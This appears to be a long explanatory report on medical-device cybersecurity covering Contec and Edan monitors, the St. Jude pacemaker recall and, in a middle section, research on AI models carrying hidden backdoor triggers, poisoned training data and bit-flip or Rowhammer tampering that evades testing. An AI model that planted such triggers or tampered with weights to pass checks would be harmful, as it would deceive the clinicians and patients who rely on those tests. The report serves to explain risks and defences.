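Florida's attorney general began an investigation under the state's consumer protection law in June 2025. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Issues Subpoenas to Companies Selling Medical Devices* (2025) announced only subpoenas to Contec and Epsimed, and a later release still listed the case as subpoenas, although WUSF's *Florida's AG sues Chinese maker of patient monitors, alleging cybersecurity risks* (2025) called it a lawsuit.

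The office alleges that the companies hid serious security problems and that Contec falsely described the monitors as FDA-approved. The second allegation may be correct in a narrow sense, because the FDA cleared the CMS8000, and approval is a separate process that the device did not need. Buyers who saw the claim might reasonably have inferred that the FDA had examined the monitor's security, but the 2011 summary contains no sign that it had.

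On 9 March 2026, the governor of Texas told state health agencies and public university systems to review their security and purchasing rules (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs State Health Agencies to Address Potential CCP-Connected Cybersecurity Risks*, 2026). StateScoop reports that they had until 17 April to comply and also had to catalogue every medical device that can transmit data. Both the CMS8000 and the MN-120 were on the state's list of prohibited technologies. The catalogue is useful whatever Contec intended, because hospitals need to know which devices they have before they can disconnect any of them.

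### The Edan recalls

Edan, another manufacturer of patient monitors, had used addresses from the same block. It began a recall on 24 October 2025 after the FDA wrote to it about possible cybersecurity problems. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall EDAN* (2026), Edan's manual used an inappropriate public internet address as an example, and the company had also set such an address as the factory default. The FDA attributed the problem to device design.

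This lends some support to Claroty's explanation. If two manufacturers put addresses from one university's block in their manuals, a careless habit or a shared source seems more likely than a secret plan by Contec. The Edan record helps explain the address, but it does not describe a function that overwrites the monitor's software, so it does not answer CISA's objections to the update process.

That FDA entry covers 342 bedside monitors. A second entry in the same recall covers 195 central monitoring systems, and a third, which PlainRecalls (2026) reproduces, covers 11,987 units of a smaller vital signs monitor. Hospitals could keep using all of them. Edan sent customers a correction to the manual and told them to check each device's network settings and replace the public address if they found it.

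Unlike Contec's patch, Edan's remedy preserves remote monitoring, but it depends on staff checking more than 12,000 devices correctly. There is no mention of new software in the FDA's record. Unless Edan also changes the default address, a technician who later resets a monitor to its factory settings might restore the old one.

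## AI models changed before or after they are tested

The Contec monitor would run new software without checking where it came from. If a device relies on an AI model, someone could also alter the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Even a small model can have millions of weights, and an inspector can learn very little about what the model will do by reading them.

A passing test result can mislead in two ways. The model may already contain a hidden trigger that no test case sets off. Or the model may be sound when it passes, but someone changes its weights afterwards, so the result no longer describes the model in use. The usual checks for changed weights will not detect a trigger that was there from the start.

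The evidence on both kinds of change comes from mathematical proofs and from experiments on general image and language models. None of the experiments described here involved a medical device. They show that an altered model can pass a test, but not that anyone has altered a diagnostic model.

### Why a test misses a hidden trigger

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that guarantees approval when an application is changed very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. The company then sells guaranteed approval to applicants.

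Suppose the bank tested the model on 3,000 applications without an error, which gives an upper bound of 0.1% on its error rate. If the trigger appears by chance in one in a million ordinary applications, the test had only a 0.3% chance of including it, and a careful attacker would choose a far rarer trigger.

The bound is still correct for ordinary applications, but the company's customers choose their inputs, so the condition on live inputs no longer holds. An attacker has to find a natural weakness before exploiting it, whereas the company planted this one and knows how to reach it.

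### The undetectability theorem

Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a more thorough tester could do better. In their definition, the planter produces a model and a secret key that lets him change any input slightly so that the model gives the answer he wants. The trigger is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish this model from one trained honestly. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

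"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results. One concerns black-box testers, who can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot look inside the model. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, then any training procedure can be modified to plant a trigger that these testers cannot detect. The existence of one-way functions is a very mild assumption in cryptography, since secure digital signatures require them.

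The proof uses digital signatures. The altered model checks whether part of each input is a valid signature. If it is, the model gives the answer chosen by whoever altered it. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original. A tester who found an input on which the two models differed would have forged a signature, which the proof assumes they cannot do. Even someone who has seen several inputs with valid signatures cannot make a new one.

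The other result concerns white-box testers, who have all the weights and the training data. For one type of simple network, the planter can hide a trigger from any efficient white-box tester by running the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampering only with the random numbers the algorithm starts from. This result assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers rests on the same kind of assumption. Unlike with the signature version, anyone who sees one triggered input can work out how to trigger others.

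The theorem also limits attempts to certify that a model withstands small changes to its inputs. Even if a training method always produced models with this property, a dishonest trainer could produce a model that no efficient tester could distinguish from one of these, although every input has a close neighbour that the model gets wrong. Efficient inspection of the finished model therefore cannot certify that it withstands such changes.

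### What the theorem does not show

The black-box theorem applies to every kind of model, but only when testers cannot read the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from testers who can, though they thought some versions might be hard to spot.

The white-box theorem covers far fewer models. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), it applies only to networks with a single hidden layer and weights drawn from a known random distribution. The proof does not apply to a pre-trained model, because its weights are fixed and nobody can write down their distribution. Most commercial models also have many layers.

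Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, found another weakness in the lattice-based construction. An outsider without the key can efficiently produce misleading inputs at least as strong as those of the person who planted the backdoor, so the hidden trigger gives its owner no advantage in producing them.

They also extended the theory to deep networks, with a stronger form of secrecy. Apart from a small error term, no algorithm can distinguish the altered model from an honest one, however much computing power it has. Someone with the key can make a large change to an input while barely changing the model's output, which could help hide a real difference between images from a system that compares them. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently do anything close to this.

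The extension requires the first layer to compress the input and to consist of random numbers that training never adjusts. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences very much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, as pixel values are. Developers of large models normally train the first layer too, so the result does not cover those models. Bogdanov and colleagues cite other new work, on pre-trained image classifiers, that relies on different assumptions and gives a weaker kind of secrecy.

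According to Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, an attacker who plants a backdoor only by supplying training data has less power than one who runs the training. If the attacker's labelled examples taught the model to recognise a trigger, a defender with similar examples can train another model in the same way to recognise it. A trigger too complicated for the defender to learn this way was also too complicated for the attacker to plant. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no trigger that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

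This does not contradict the 2022 theorem, in which the attacker writes the trigger into the weights or the random numbers instead of teaching it through labels. It also offers limited reassurance, because the defender needs as many examples of triggered inputs as the attacker used. These examples usually come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigations after an attack, so a hospital that does not suspect an attack will not have any.

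### Removing a trigger without finding it

An undetectable trigger may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a trigger without detecting it to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

The simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results, which cancels out the u. Each of the three additions is effectively random, so each has about a 15% chance of hitting a bad input, and all three are correct at least 55% of the time. If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, it will almost certainly be correct. An attacker who has corrupted the program's answer for one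 particular x and y gains nothing, because the user never enters that pair.

The method works because the simple structure of addition lets the user replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues extend it to tasks where the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other mathematical forms. They assume nothing about the suspect model except a level of accuracy that the user can check. But they prove that no such method works for every task, and they describe their results as preliminary. A simple formula based on a scan's pixels probably can't come close to determining whether it shows cancer, so the method currently offers little help to a radiology department.

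Two other familiar remedies, randomised smoothing and further training, are also limited. Randomised smoothing can neutralise a trigger if the defender knows how far the planter needs to move the input, but a planter who knows how much noise the defender will add can design the trigger to survive it. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a planter can convert any network into one that gives the same answers and does not change under ordinary further training.

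### Altered models with normal scores

Altering a model may barely change its ordinary scores, even when the attack uses no cryptography. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) simulated a dishonest provider that a company pays to train its model. The provider interfered with part of the training to change the model's answers on ten chosen cases, and all ten changes succeeded. The image classifier, a ResNet, was 93.14% accurate after normal training and 93.06% accurate after the attack.

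If the accuracy figures come from 10,000 images, the size of the standard test set for this task, each has a standard error of about 0.25 percentage points. The difference of 0.08 points is about a third of that. A language model also gave the wrong answer on all ten of its targets, and its accuracy rose by 0.024 points.

The provider changed the answers to ten particular inputs and did not plant a general signal, so these were not hidden triggers in the strict sense. Testing would miss them just as it would miss a hidden trigger, because the test set does not include the ten inputs. In a diagnostic model, though, changing the answer for one known patient would give the provider less control than a trigger that changed it for anyone whose scan carries a mark.

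Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested triggers on three simple classifiers and small greyscale images. The triggers worked on 96.7% to 100% of the images that carried them. Accuracy on ordinary images of handwritten digits changed by at most 1.15 points, and on images of clothing it fell by up to 3.3 points. Giving random wrong labels to a fifth of the training images reduced one classifier's accuracy on digits by 7 points, so this cruder attack was easier to notice than the triggers.

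Poisoned data can raise a model's score on a benchmark, a public test for comparing models. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, examined poisoned data that a developer might adopt because it improves that score. The score rose in all 30 combinations of task, model and type of access they tested, and the triggers worked on 82% to 100% of new inputs. In the six combinations where the attacker supplied only training data and left the benchmark untouched, scores rose by 2 to 37 points.

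The same data that planted the trigger also improved the model's scores, which would normally reassure a buyer. Wu and colleagues ran each combination only once, on models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, and did not measure whether developers would adopt the data. When they trained models on preferences between pairs of answers instead, the triggers worked at most 30% of the time.

Two existing filters missed nearly all the poisoned examples. Both flagged examples with unusually high scores, but the poisoned ones tended to score unusually low. Wu and colleagues suggest that filtering out low-scoring examples instead might work, at least until attackers adapt.

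### Checking the training itself

If tests of the finished model cannot reveal tampering, a buyer can check how the provider trained it. Su and colleagues propose a scheme in which the buyer publishes the data, settings and random numbers in advance. The provider trains the model and commits to a record of its intermediate states. Auditors then repeat randomly chosen parts of the run and compare the gradients, which determine how training adjusts the weights.

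Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so honest results never match exactly. The auditors allow a small tolerance based on honest runs. In tests under fixed training conditions, fewer than 0.5% of checks on honest runs failed. The check caught every simple form of cheating that Su and colleagues tried. They also simulated a provider who knew the tolerance and tried to change chosen answers while staying within it. The provider changed none of them, compared with between 86% and 100% without the check.

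These figures apply to the parts of the training run that auditors repeat. In one recommended setup, the run has 500 parts, auditors repeat 25 of them, and the extra computation is about 14%. A provider who tampers with one part has a 5% chance of being caught, which rises to about 40% for ten parts.

The scheme compensates for this by requiring a deposit from the provider, about $500 in this setup. The provider loses the deposit if an audit fails, which makes cheating unprofitable on average. This is a sensible deterrent for a provider who wants to save on computing costs, but much less convincing for one who has been bribed to plant a trigger, because the buyer cannot know how large the bribe was. Su and colleagues also assume that most auditors are honest.

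Repeating the training does not help if the buyer's own data are poisoned, because a provider who trains honestly on them will plant the trigger and still pass the audit. The published random numbers do help against the 2022 white-box construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, who recommended that the buyer supply the numbers or require proof that they are genuine.

### Damage from a few changed bits

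Someone can also alter a model after it has passed its tests. The simplest way is to replace the whole weight file, but much smaller changes can be enough. Computers store each weight as bits, which are 0s and 1s, and flipping certain bits changes the weight enormously.

In the best-known result, *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) reports that flipping 13 of the 93 million bits in ResNet-18, a small image classifier, reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing among a thousand categories. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 500 flips reduced the accuracy of a ten-category version to 10.1%, also about the level of random guessing. An attack on a language model with 8 billion parameters cut its score on a multiple-choice exam from 70% to 37%.

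Attackers carefully choose the bits they flip, and random flips usually do far less damage. People would soon notice if a model's answers became no better than guesses, so a hospital has more reason to fear a change that leaves most of the answers right.

Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) studied changes of this kind in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*. When many users share the same opening instructions, a language model can process them once and keep the result in memory. Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped single bits in this stored result, without changing the model's weights, and counted how often the model's answers changed and how often a correct answer became wrong. The figures below are for one of the two kinds of flip they studied, and the other kind gave almost the same results.

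| Task | Correct answers that changed in any way | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 13% | 0.29% |
| Trivia questions | 0.53% | 0.31% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% |

Most of the changes on the coding and reasoning tasks were harmless, such as a different wording of the same answer. Nearly all the harm occurred on questions that the model sometimes got wrong anyway. In another task, the model had instructions to refuse to give medical advice. With 11 of the 30 flips, it responded to at least one request by refusing and then giving a medical opinion anyway, for example that redness can indicate an infection that needs treatment. All of this harm came from two of the 100 requests, so the test gives little indication of how common the problem would be.

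Even the smallest figure in the last column matters for a strict guarantee. Suppose a system has a guaranteed failure rate of 0.1%, and a flipped bit makes 0.29% of its correct answers wrong. The failure rate could rise to about 0.39%, or about four errors in a thousand answers instead of one. The wrong answers mostly looked like ordinary mistakes, so staff who noticed the extra errors would have no particular reason to suspect the memory.

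### Simulated flips and real hardware

Yamamoto and Matsuura, like the researchers who found the 13 bits in ResNet-18, made their changes in software on a computer they controlled. The *SANAI* study also simulated its memory errors. Simulations show what would happen if the right bit flipped, but not whether an attacker could flip it.

Attackers have some ability to alter a model on real hardware after it is tested. In an effect called Rowhammer, a program accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip, including bits the program has no permission to change. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite work by others who used Rowhammer to degrade image classifiers in ordinary computer memory and to make language models on graphics chips ignore their safety training. In one case, flipping a single bit in physical memory planted a hidden trigger. An attacker could therefore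 add a trigger after the test, and repeating the test might not reveal it.

But these demonstrations fall well short of an attack on a working service. The graphics chips on which Yamamoto and Matsuura describe physical bit flips all use GDDR6 memory. They know of no flips on chips with high-bandwidth memory, which most large data-centre processors use. Their scenario also requires the attacker to share a chip with the victim, and the chip to lack working error correction. Nobody has shown the final step, placing a flip in stored instructions that remain in memory for a long time.

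In April 2026, Yamamoto and Matsuura reported the problem to the maintainers of vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models, and proposed a patch. The maintainers declined the report because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments. Yamamoto and Matsuura originally scored the problem's severity at 1.8 out of 10 but have since raised the score to 5.3, partly because the attacker would not need physical access to the machine.

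The maintainers' judgement is reasonable for an organisation that runs models on its own machines, where no stranger shares the chip. It is less reasonable for one that rents part of a chip from a cloud provider, since some providers leave error correction off by default. The *SANAI* study notes that low voltage, ageing and radiation also flip bits, which is a good argument for a repair even where there are no attackers. Yamamoto and Matsuura's remedy is a checksum, a short code computed from the stored data and checked before each use. In their tests, it caught all 120 flips, gave no false alarms and barely slowed the system.

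### What each defence catches

Like the signature on a scan, a signature on a file of weights shows that nobody has changed the file since the developer signed it. It does not protect against a hidden trigger that was already in the file, so the signature is valid even if a dishonest trainer planted a trigger before signing.

A signature is most useful if it covers the exact file that the tester examined. Hospitals can then confirm that a published test result applies to the model they have. Such a signature would also strengthen Srivastava's proposed register of test results, because it would no longer match if an attacker changed the weights without reporting it.

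The earlier formula for the total chance of harm shows how much signatures can help. If the guaranteed failure rate is 0.1%, and the chances of a planted trigger and of a later change to the weights are 0.5% each, the chance of harm is at most 1.1%. Signatures that worked perfectly would lower that limit to 0.6%, which is still six times the guaranteed rate. The remaining 0.5% is the chance of a planted trigger, which depends on how far the hospital can trust whoever trained the model.

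Someone also has to check the signature. If the device checks it at every start-up, it will reject a file that an intruder replaced or a faulty download damaged. But the check covers only the file as it was at start-up. A bedside device may run for months, and a bit that flips in its working memory after the file loads will go unnoticed until the next restart unless the device repeats the check.

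Error-correcting memory covers part of this gap. It stores extra bits with each small group of data, which usually allow it to correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips in the same group can go undetected. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite an attack on one graphics card with error correction turned on that caused 94 detected errors for every undetected one. The chip maker NVIDIA recommends turning error correction on, but it uses some memory and slows the chip. It also does not check whether the data were right when they were stored, so it would not detect an intruder loading a different set of weights.

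Rahaman and colleagues propose hiding the extra bits inside the least important parts of the weights, which needs no additional memory. In their simulations, this restored the ten-category image classifier from 10.1% to 94.9% and the language model from 37% to its original 70%. The design assumes that errors affect the protected weights but not the ones that hold the extra bits, though a real attacker might corrupt both. It also assumes that the attacker does not know the secret key that determines how the data are arranged.

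*BARE-AI* describes a system that monitors a model for damage while it runs by comparing the activity in each layer of the network with the pattern of a clean model. It detected damage with up to 98% accuracy in image models and between 74% and 95% in language models. It could repair most of the damage to image models, but only some of the damage to language models. Its circuits would add about 10% to the time each answer takes, or 6% in a faster setting.

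This approach needs a clean model for comparison. If the model already had a hidden trigger when the developers recorded its normal activity, the monitor would classify the altered model as normal. A triggered input might still produce unusual activity, but the monitor was designed to detect flipped bits, and its reported results are for that task.

| Defence | Hidden trigger present at the test | Weights changed after the test |
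|---|---|---|
| Repeating parts of the training | Catches some tampering by the trainer, but not poisoned data from the buyer | No |
| Signed weights | No | Any change to the file, if someone checks the signature |
| Check at start-up | No | Changes made before the device loads the weights |
| Error-correcting memory | No | Most flipped bits, but not a replaced file |
| Monitoring while running | Not demonstrated | Many harmful bit flips |

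Checks for changed weights also depend on the software that runs them. Someone who can replace a device's firmware can replace the signature check with one that reports every file as valid. Manufacturers can make this harder by putting the first check in memory that nobody can rewrite after the device leaves the factory. That check verifies the firmware before the firmware verifies the weights.

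## The St. Jude pacemaker vulnerabilities and the firmware recall

In August 2017, Abbott recalled about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States to fix security flaws in the firmware of models it had acquired with St. Jude Medical. The fix was a firmware update, and both Abbott and the FDA advised against removing the devices. The update carried some risk because installation occasionally fails, and the pacemakers were already controlling patients' heartbeats. Doctors knew roughly how often earlier updates had failed, but nobody knew how often attacks would happen without this one.

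### The short seller's report

A pacemaker sends electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly. An implantable defibrillator can also shock a heart that beats dangerously fast. Many of St. Jude's models communicated by radio with Merlin@home, a transmitter in the patient's home that passed data to the clinic.

In August 2016, the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report, based on research by the security company MedSec, alleging that attackers could exploit this system. According to Cardiovascular Business' *Can implantable CV devices be hacked?*, the report claimed that radio traffic could make some pacemakers crash and that an intruder could change a device's commands, causing inappropriate pacing or shocks.

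Muddy Waters had sold St. Jude's shares short, so it stood to profit if their price fell. Fortune (2017) reports that the firm disclosed this position along with the allegations, which it thought could wreck St. Jude's planned $25 billion sale to Abbott. According to the security company Bitdefender, Muddy Waters had not consulted St. Jude before publishing.

St. Jude said that the concerns were not valid or accurate, and it sued both Muddy Waters and MedSec. NetSec.news' *FDA Confirms Vulnerabilities in St. Jude Medical Devices* mentions that independent researchers found the results of one test of the devices inconclusive. That weakened part of the evidence but did not refute the allegations, since a device can be vulnerable even if one test fails to prove it. Patients had to decide whom to believe when both sides had a financial interest, as Muddy Waters would profit if the share price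 fell and St. Jude was trying to complete a sale.

### The FDA's confirmation and the first patch

On 9 January 2017, five days after Abbott completed its purchase of St. Jude, the FDA confirmed that an unauthorised person could alter a Merlin@home transmitter and use it to reach a patient's implanted device. According to the American Hospital Association's summary of the warning (2017), that person could change the device's programming commands remotely, though the FDA had no reports of harm to patients. Such changes could rapidly drain the battery or cause inappropriate pacing or shocks. Fornell (2017) wrote in a cardiology magazine that the FDA's confirmation seemed to contradict St. Jude's denial.

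A software patch for the transmitter came out the same day. According to an FDA inspection record, St. Jude made a pilot release of a repair on 7 December 2016, within four months of rejecting the report. An outside security firm verified that the patch worked, according to a government advisory republished by AusCERT, an Australian security organisation.

This patch reached the transmitters over the network, so patients did not need to visit a clinic. The FDA told patients to keep their transmitters connected and judged that the health benefits of home monitoring outweighed the security risk. Eight years later, it advised hospitals to unplug the Contec monitor's network cable, which makes sense because Contec, unlike St. Jude, had no working patch to send.

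### The warning letter of April 2017

In February 2017, FDA investigators inspected the former St. Jude plant in Sylmar, California. On 12 April, the FDA sent Abbott a *Warning Letter* (2017) about security flaws and failing batteries. The agency objected to how St. Jude had estimated the risks of both.

St. Jude left an outside party's findings about the security of its devices out of its own risk assessments. According to Walker's *FDA Warns on Abbott's St. Jude Pacemakers and Defibrillators*, the FDA wrote that the omission made the estimated risks look acceptable, although the outside report had found several of them "not adequately controlled". An estimate that omits unfavourable evidence is unreliable for the same reason as a test report that omits one sample in six.

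The battery problem came from lithium clusters that could cause a short circuit and drain a defibrillator early. Yahoo's *Abbott's St. Jude Medical Hit With FDA Warning Letter* reports the FDA's objection that St. Jude had counted only "confirmed" shorts and so underestimated how often they occurred. Suppose a manufacturer examines 100 batteries that ran down early, confirms a short in 40 and cannot establish the cause in the other 60. The true number of shorts is between 40 and 100, so 40 is the figure most favourable to the manufacturer.

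Walker reports that two deaths had been linked to the battery malfunction and none to hacking. An Abbott spokesman quoted by MassDevice replied that patient safety came first, that the company was working on the problems, and that it had bought St. Jude only that January.

### The recall

Abbott announced the pacemaker update on 28 August 2017, and the FDA published its notice the next day. BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017) reprints the notice in full. The FDA confirmed in the notice that someone other than the patient's doctor could use commercially available equipment to access a pacemaker and change its commands. The changed commands could harm the patient by draining the battery quickly or pacing the heart inappropriately. The agency knew of no such harm in the 465,000 American patients with these pacemakers.

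According to the US government's technical advisory, CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), an attacker would have to be near the patient and highly skilled. The advisory gives the most serious flaw a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, which reflects how difficult an attack would be and how much damage it could do. Doctors could not convert this score into a probability that someone would try an attack.

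The new firmware requires any device that tries to communicate with the pacemaker to show that it is authorised. Installation requires a clinic visit and takes about three minutes. During installation, the pacemaker runs in a backup mode that paces the heart at 67 beats per minute, and it should then return to the patient's own settings. Abbott preinstalled the firmware on pacemakers it made from 28 August.

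### Expected malfunctions and unknown attacks

The FDA's notice included the malfunction rates that St. Jude had seen in earlier firmware updates. If all 465,000 patients had the new update and it failed equally often, the expected numbers would be:

| Malfunction | Rate in earlier updates | Expected among 465,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Update incomplete, so the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | 749 |
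| Loss of the patient's settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| Loss of diagnostic data | None reported | – |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | 14 |
| Total | 0.187% | 870 |

Most of these malfunctions are mild. If the old firmware reloads, the pacemaker works as it did before the update, and if the settings are lost, a doctor who has printed them can restore them. The 14 complete failures would be much more serious, especially for patients whose hearts do not beat reliably without a pacemaker.

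The notice gives the malfunction rates but not the number of updates, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals from it. The rarest malfunction is the hardest to estimate. If its 0.003% rate came from one failure in about 33,000 updates, the 95% upper bound would be 0.014%, or 66 patients instead of 14.

Kevin Fu, a security researcher, and Daniel Kramer, a physician, raised a related objection in the medical journal JAMA. Mezher (2017) reports in *Experts Look For Lessons in FDA's Pacemaker Cybersecurity Recall* that they warned that Abbott had extrapolated its rates from other circumstances, and that the true rate might not emerge until tens of thousands of patients had the update. They thought the FDA and Abbott should have tried the update at a few clinics first. A pilot could have measured the rate of common malfunctions, and it might have revealed problems with the screens that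 doctors used to install the update. It could not have measured the rate of complete failures, since it takes about 100,000 updates without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.003%.

CISA told doctors to consider both the risk of an attack and the risk of the update, but gave no figure for the risk of an attack. It is hard to see how anyone could have estimated one, because there was no attack rate to extrapolate and the chance of compromise depended on whether anyone with the necessary skill wanted to harm a pacemaker patient.

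A doctor could still work out how high that chance would have to be to justify the update. Suppose a successful attack does as much harm as a complete loss of function, and ignore the milder malfunctions. The update then does more good than harm if it prevents more than 14 successful attacks among the 465,000 patients over the remaining life of their pacemakers, or about one per 33,000 patients. Someone who expects a handful of attacks at most should be reluctant to update, while someone who thinks a criminal might target dozens of patients should want the update soon. The published rates make this threshold fairly clear, but they don't help a doctor estimate whether the number of attacks would exceed it.

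### The advice to doctors and patients

The FDA left the decision to each patient and doctor. It asked them to discuss the update at the next regular appointment, which suggests that it did not consider the danger urgent. It also asked them to consider how much the patient depended on the pacemaker, the device's age and the patient's preference.

Patients with newer pacemakers have more to gain from the update because an attacker has more time to reach their device before a doctor replaces it with one that already has the new firmware. The update carries much the same risk whether the pacemaker has one year left or eight.

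Dependence on the pacemaker is harder to weigh, because a failed update and an attack that interferes with pacing are both most dangerous for patients whose hearts hardly beat on their own. The FDA advised doctors to consider updating these patients' pacemakers in a facility that could immediately provide temporary pacing and a replacement device. This precaution reduces the harm from a failed update without reducing the update's benefit, so it strengthens the case for updating.

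Doctors also had to print or save the patient's settings beforehand and confirm afterwards that the pacemaker had left backup mode. In Australia and New Zealand, which had 20,000 to 30,000 of the affected devices, a professional committee gave similar advice in CSANZ's *Software upgrade info* (2017). The committee added that patients whose pattern of electrical conduction can cause symptoms in backup mode should lie down during the update. It put the rate of incomplete updates at 0.61% and of lost settings at 0.23%, much higher than the FDA's figures, and did not explain the difference.

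### Who had the update and how it went

Most patients did not get the firmware update. Cardiovascular Business reports that a quarter of 10,854 patients with affected pacemakers got it in one study, and 3.9% of 155 patients did in a Canadian study. Men, younger patients and those with more recent implants were the most likely to choose it. The pattern by age and implant date fits the argument about remaining exposure.

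Abbott's *Battery Performance Alert and Cybersecurity Firmware Updates for Certain ICD & CRT-D* (2018), a letter to doctors, gave the first results of the pacemaker update. About 0.62% of the devices had an incomplete update and stayed in backup mode until Abbott's technical staff intervened. The staff resolved every case. Another 0.14% of patients complained of discomfort, such as stimulation of the diaphragm, while their pacemakers were in backup mode. Abbott had received no reports of serious harm.

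The 0.62% rate is almost four times the forecast of 0.161%, though the two figures may not cover quite the same events. At the higher rate, updating all 465,000 patients' pacemakers would have produced about 2,900 incomplete installations instead of 749. A pilot with 3,000 patients would have produced about 19 on average, compared with five at the forecast rate. Kramer and Fu were therefore right that a modest trial could have improved the advice.

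The rate of serious failures was close to the forecast. By 2020, Leslie Saxon and colleagues had data on 220,500 updated pacemakers. Doctors had to replace nine of them because they were permanently stuck in backup mode. *Radiofrequency remote monitor software patch update without cybersecurity implantable cardioverter-defibrillator firmware update*, a case report by Qian, Channels and colleagues, gives these figures and cites the study. Nine in 220,500 is 0.004%, with a 95% upper bound of 0.007%. Among 465,000 patients, that implies about 19 replacements, and probably no more than 33. A pacemaker in backup mode still paces at a fixed rate, so these failures were less dangerous than a complete loss of function.

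Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reported that 0.032% of more than 406,000 updates to pacemakers and defibrillators, or about 130, had caused complications of any kind. The rate was 0.050% for pacemakers and 0.011% for defibrillators. Abbott continued to recommend the update, but estimated that only about 25% of active devices had received it.

These figures fit poorly with the earlier letter. In 2018, discomfort alone affected 0.14% of pacemaker patients, nearly three times the rate for all pacemaker complications in 2019. The 2019 document also omits incomplete updates. Doctors may have stopped reporting minor problems once the procedure became familiar, or Abbott may have changed what it counted. The count of replaced devices is more trustworthy, because a patient who needs another operation is hard to overlook.

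The measured rates may also understate the risk to patients who declined the update. Saxon and colleagues found that patients who depended on their pacemakers were less likely to have it, so the results come disproportionately from people for whom a failed update would be less dangerous. Nine replacements in 220,500 updates is good evidence about patients similar to those who accepted the update, but weaker evidence about the rest.

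### The update for defibrillators

Abbott released similar firmware for its defibrillators in April 2018. The update covered 350,000 devices, according to HEAL Security's *Abbott releases firmware patch to fix cybersecurity flaws in 350,000 medical devices*. This time, the FDA recommended the update for all eligible patients, according to the opening of its notice, reproduced in Cardiac Rhythm News' *Battery performance alert and cybersecurity firmware updates for certain Abbott implantable cardiac*. Many patients had another reason to accept the update, because it also enabled their defibrillators to detect abnormal battery behaviour and vibrate as a warning.

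Installing the update was itself risky because an implanted defibrillator cannot give a shock during the three minutes the installation takes. Abbott told doctors to monitor patients and keep an external defibrillator available. The doctor's equipment would not offer the update if it detected that the patient's heart was already beating fast.

Two older families of defibrillator could not accept the new firmware. Doctors could permanently turn off the radio in these devices to prevent attacks through it, but the patient would lose remote monitoring. Abbott advised against this for most patients because studies had associated monitoring with better survival, although it acknowledged that the studies were retrospective and had limitations. Giving this evidence more weight than an unmeasured risk of attack seems reasonable, but a patient with a specific reason to fear an attack might decide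 differently.

Declining the update also had a risk that doctors could not have known about at first. Qian and colleagues, one of whom worked for Abbott, describe a 56-year-old woman who received painful shocks while sitting on her couch. Her transmitter had the automatic patch, but her defibrillator still had the old firmware, which treated frequent connections to the transmitter as a possible attack and put the defibrillator into backup mode.

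In backup mode, her defibrillator treated any heart rate above 146 beats per minute as dangerous, whereas the threshold in her own settings had been 160. A month earlier, she had experienced 14 hours of a common rhythm disorder, with heart rates above 150. Qian and colleagues concluded that another episode had most likely triggered the shock, but they could not be certain because backup mode stores no recording of the heart.

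Among about 83,000 monitored defibrillators of the affected types, 0.30% had reset in this way, all of them without the new firmware. Doctors had to replace eight of 196,800 defibrillators after the update, or about 0.004%. A reset is usually much less serious than replacement surgery, and doctors restored this woman's settings in the emergency department. Still, keeping the old firmware was no longer the cautious option it had seemed. A patched transmitter combined with an unpatched implant had its own failure rate, which evidence about either device alone would not have shown.

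### Disclosure for profit

Muddy Waters' supporters can argue that going public got the devices repaired. St. Jude publicly rejected the allegations, but it had a trial version of the first patch out within four months, and the FDA then confirmed the danger. According to the April warning letter, St. Jude had omitted an outside security assessment from its risk estimates, which is some reason to doubt that a private report would have worked as well.

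Abbott (2017) described the pacemaker firmware as part of "planned enhancements" that had begun with the transmitter patch in January 2017. That patch came out more than four months after the report, so Abbott's account does not show that St. Jude would have made the repairs without the report.

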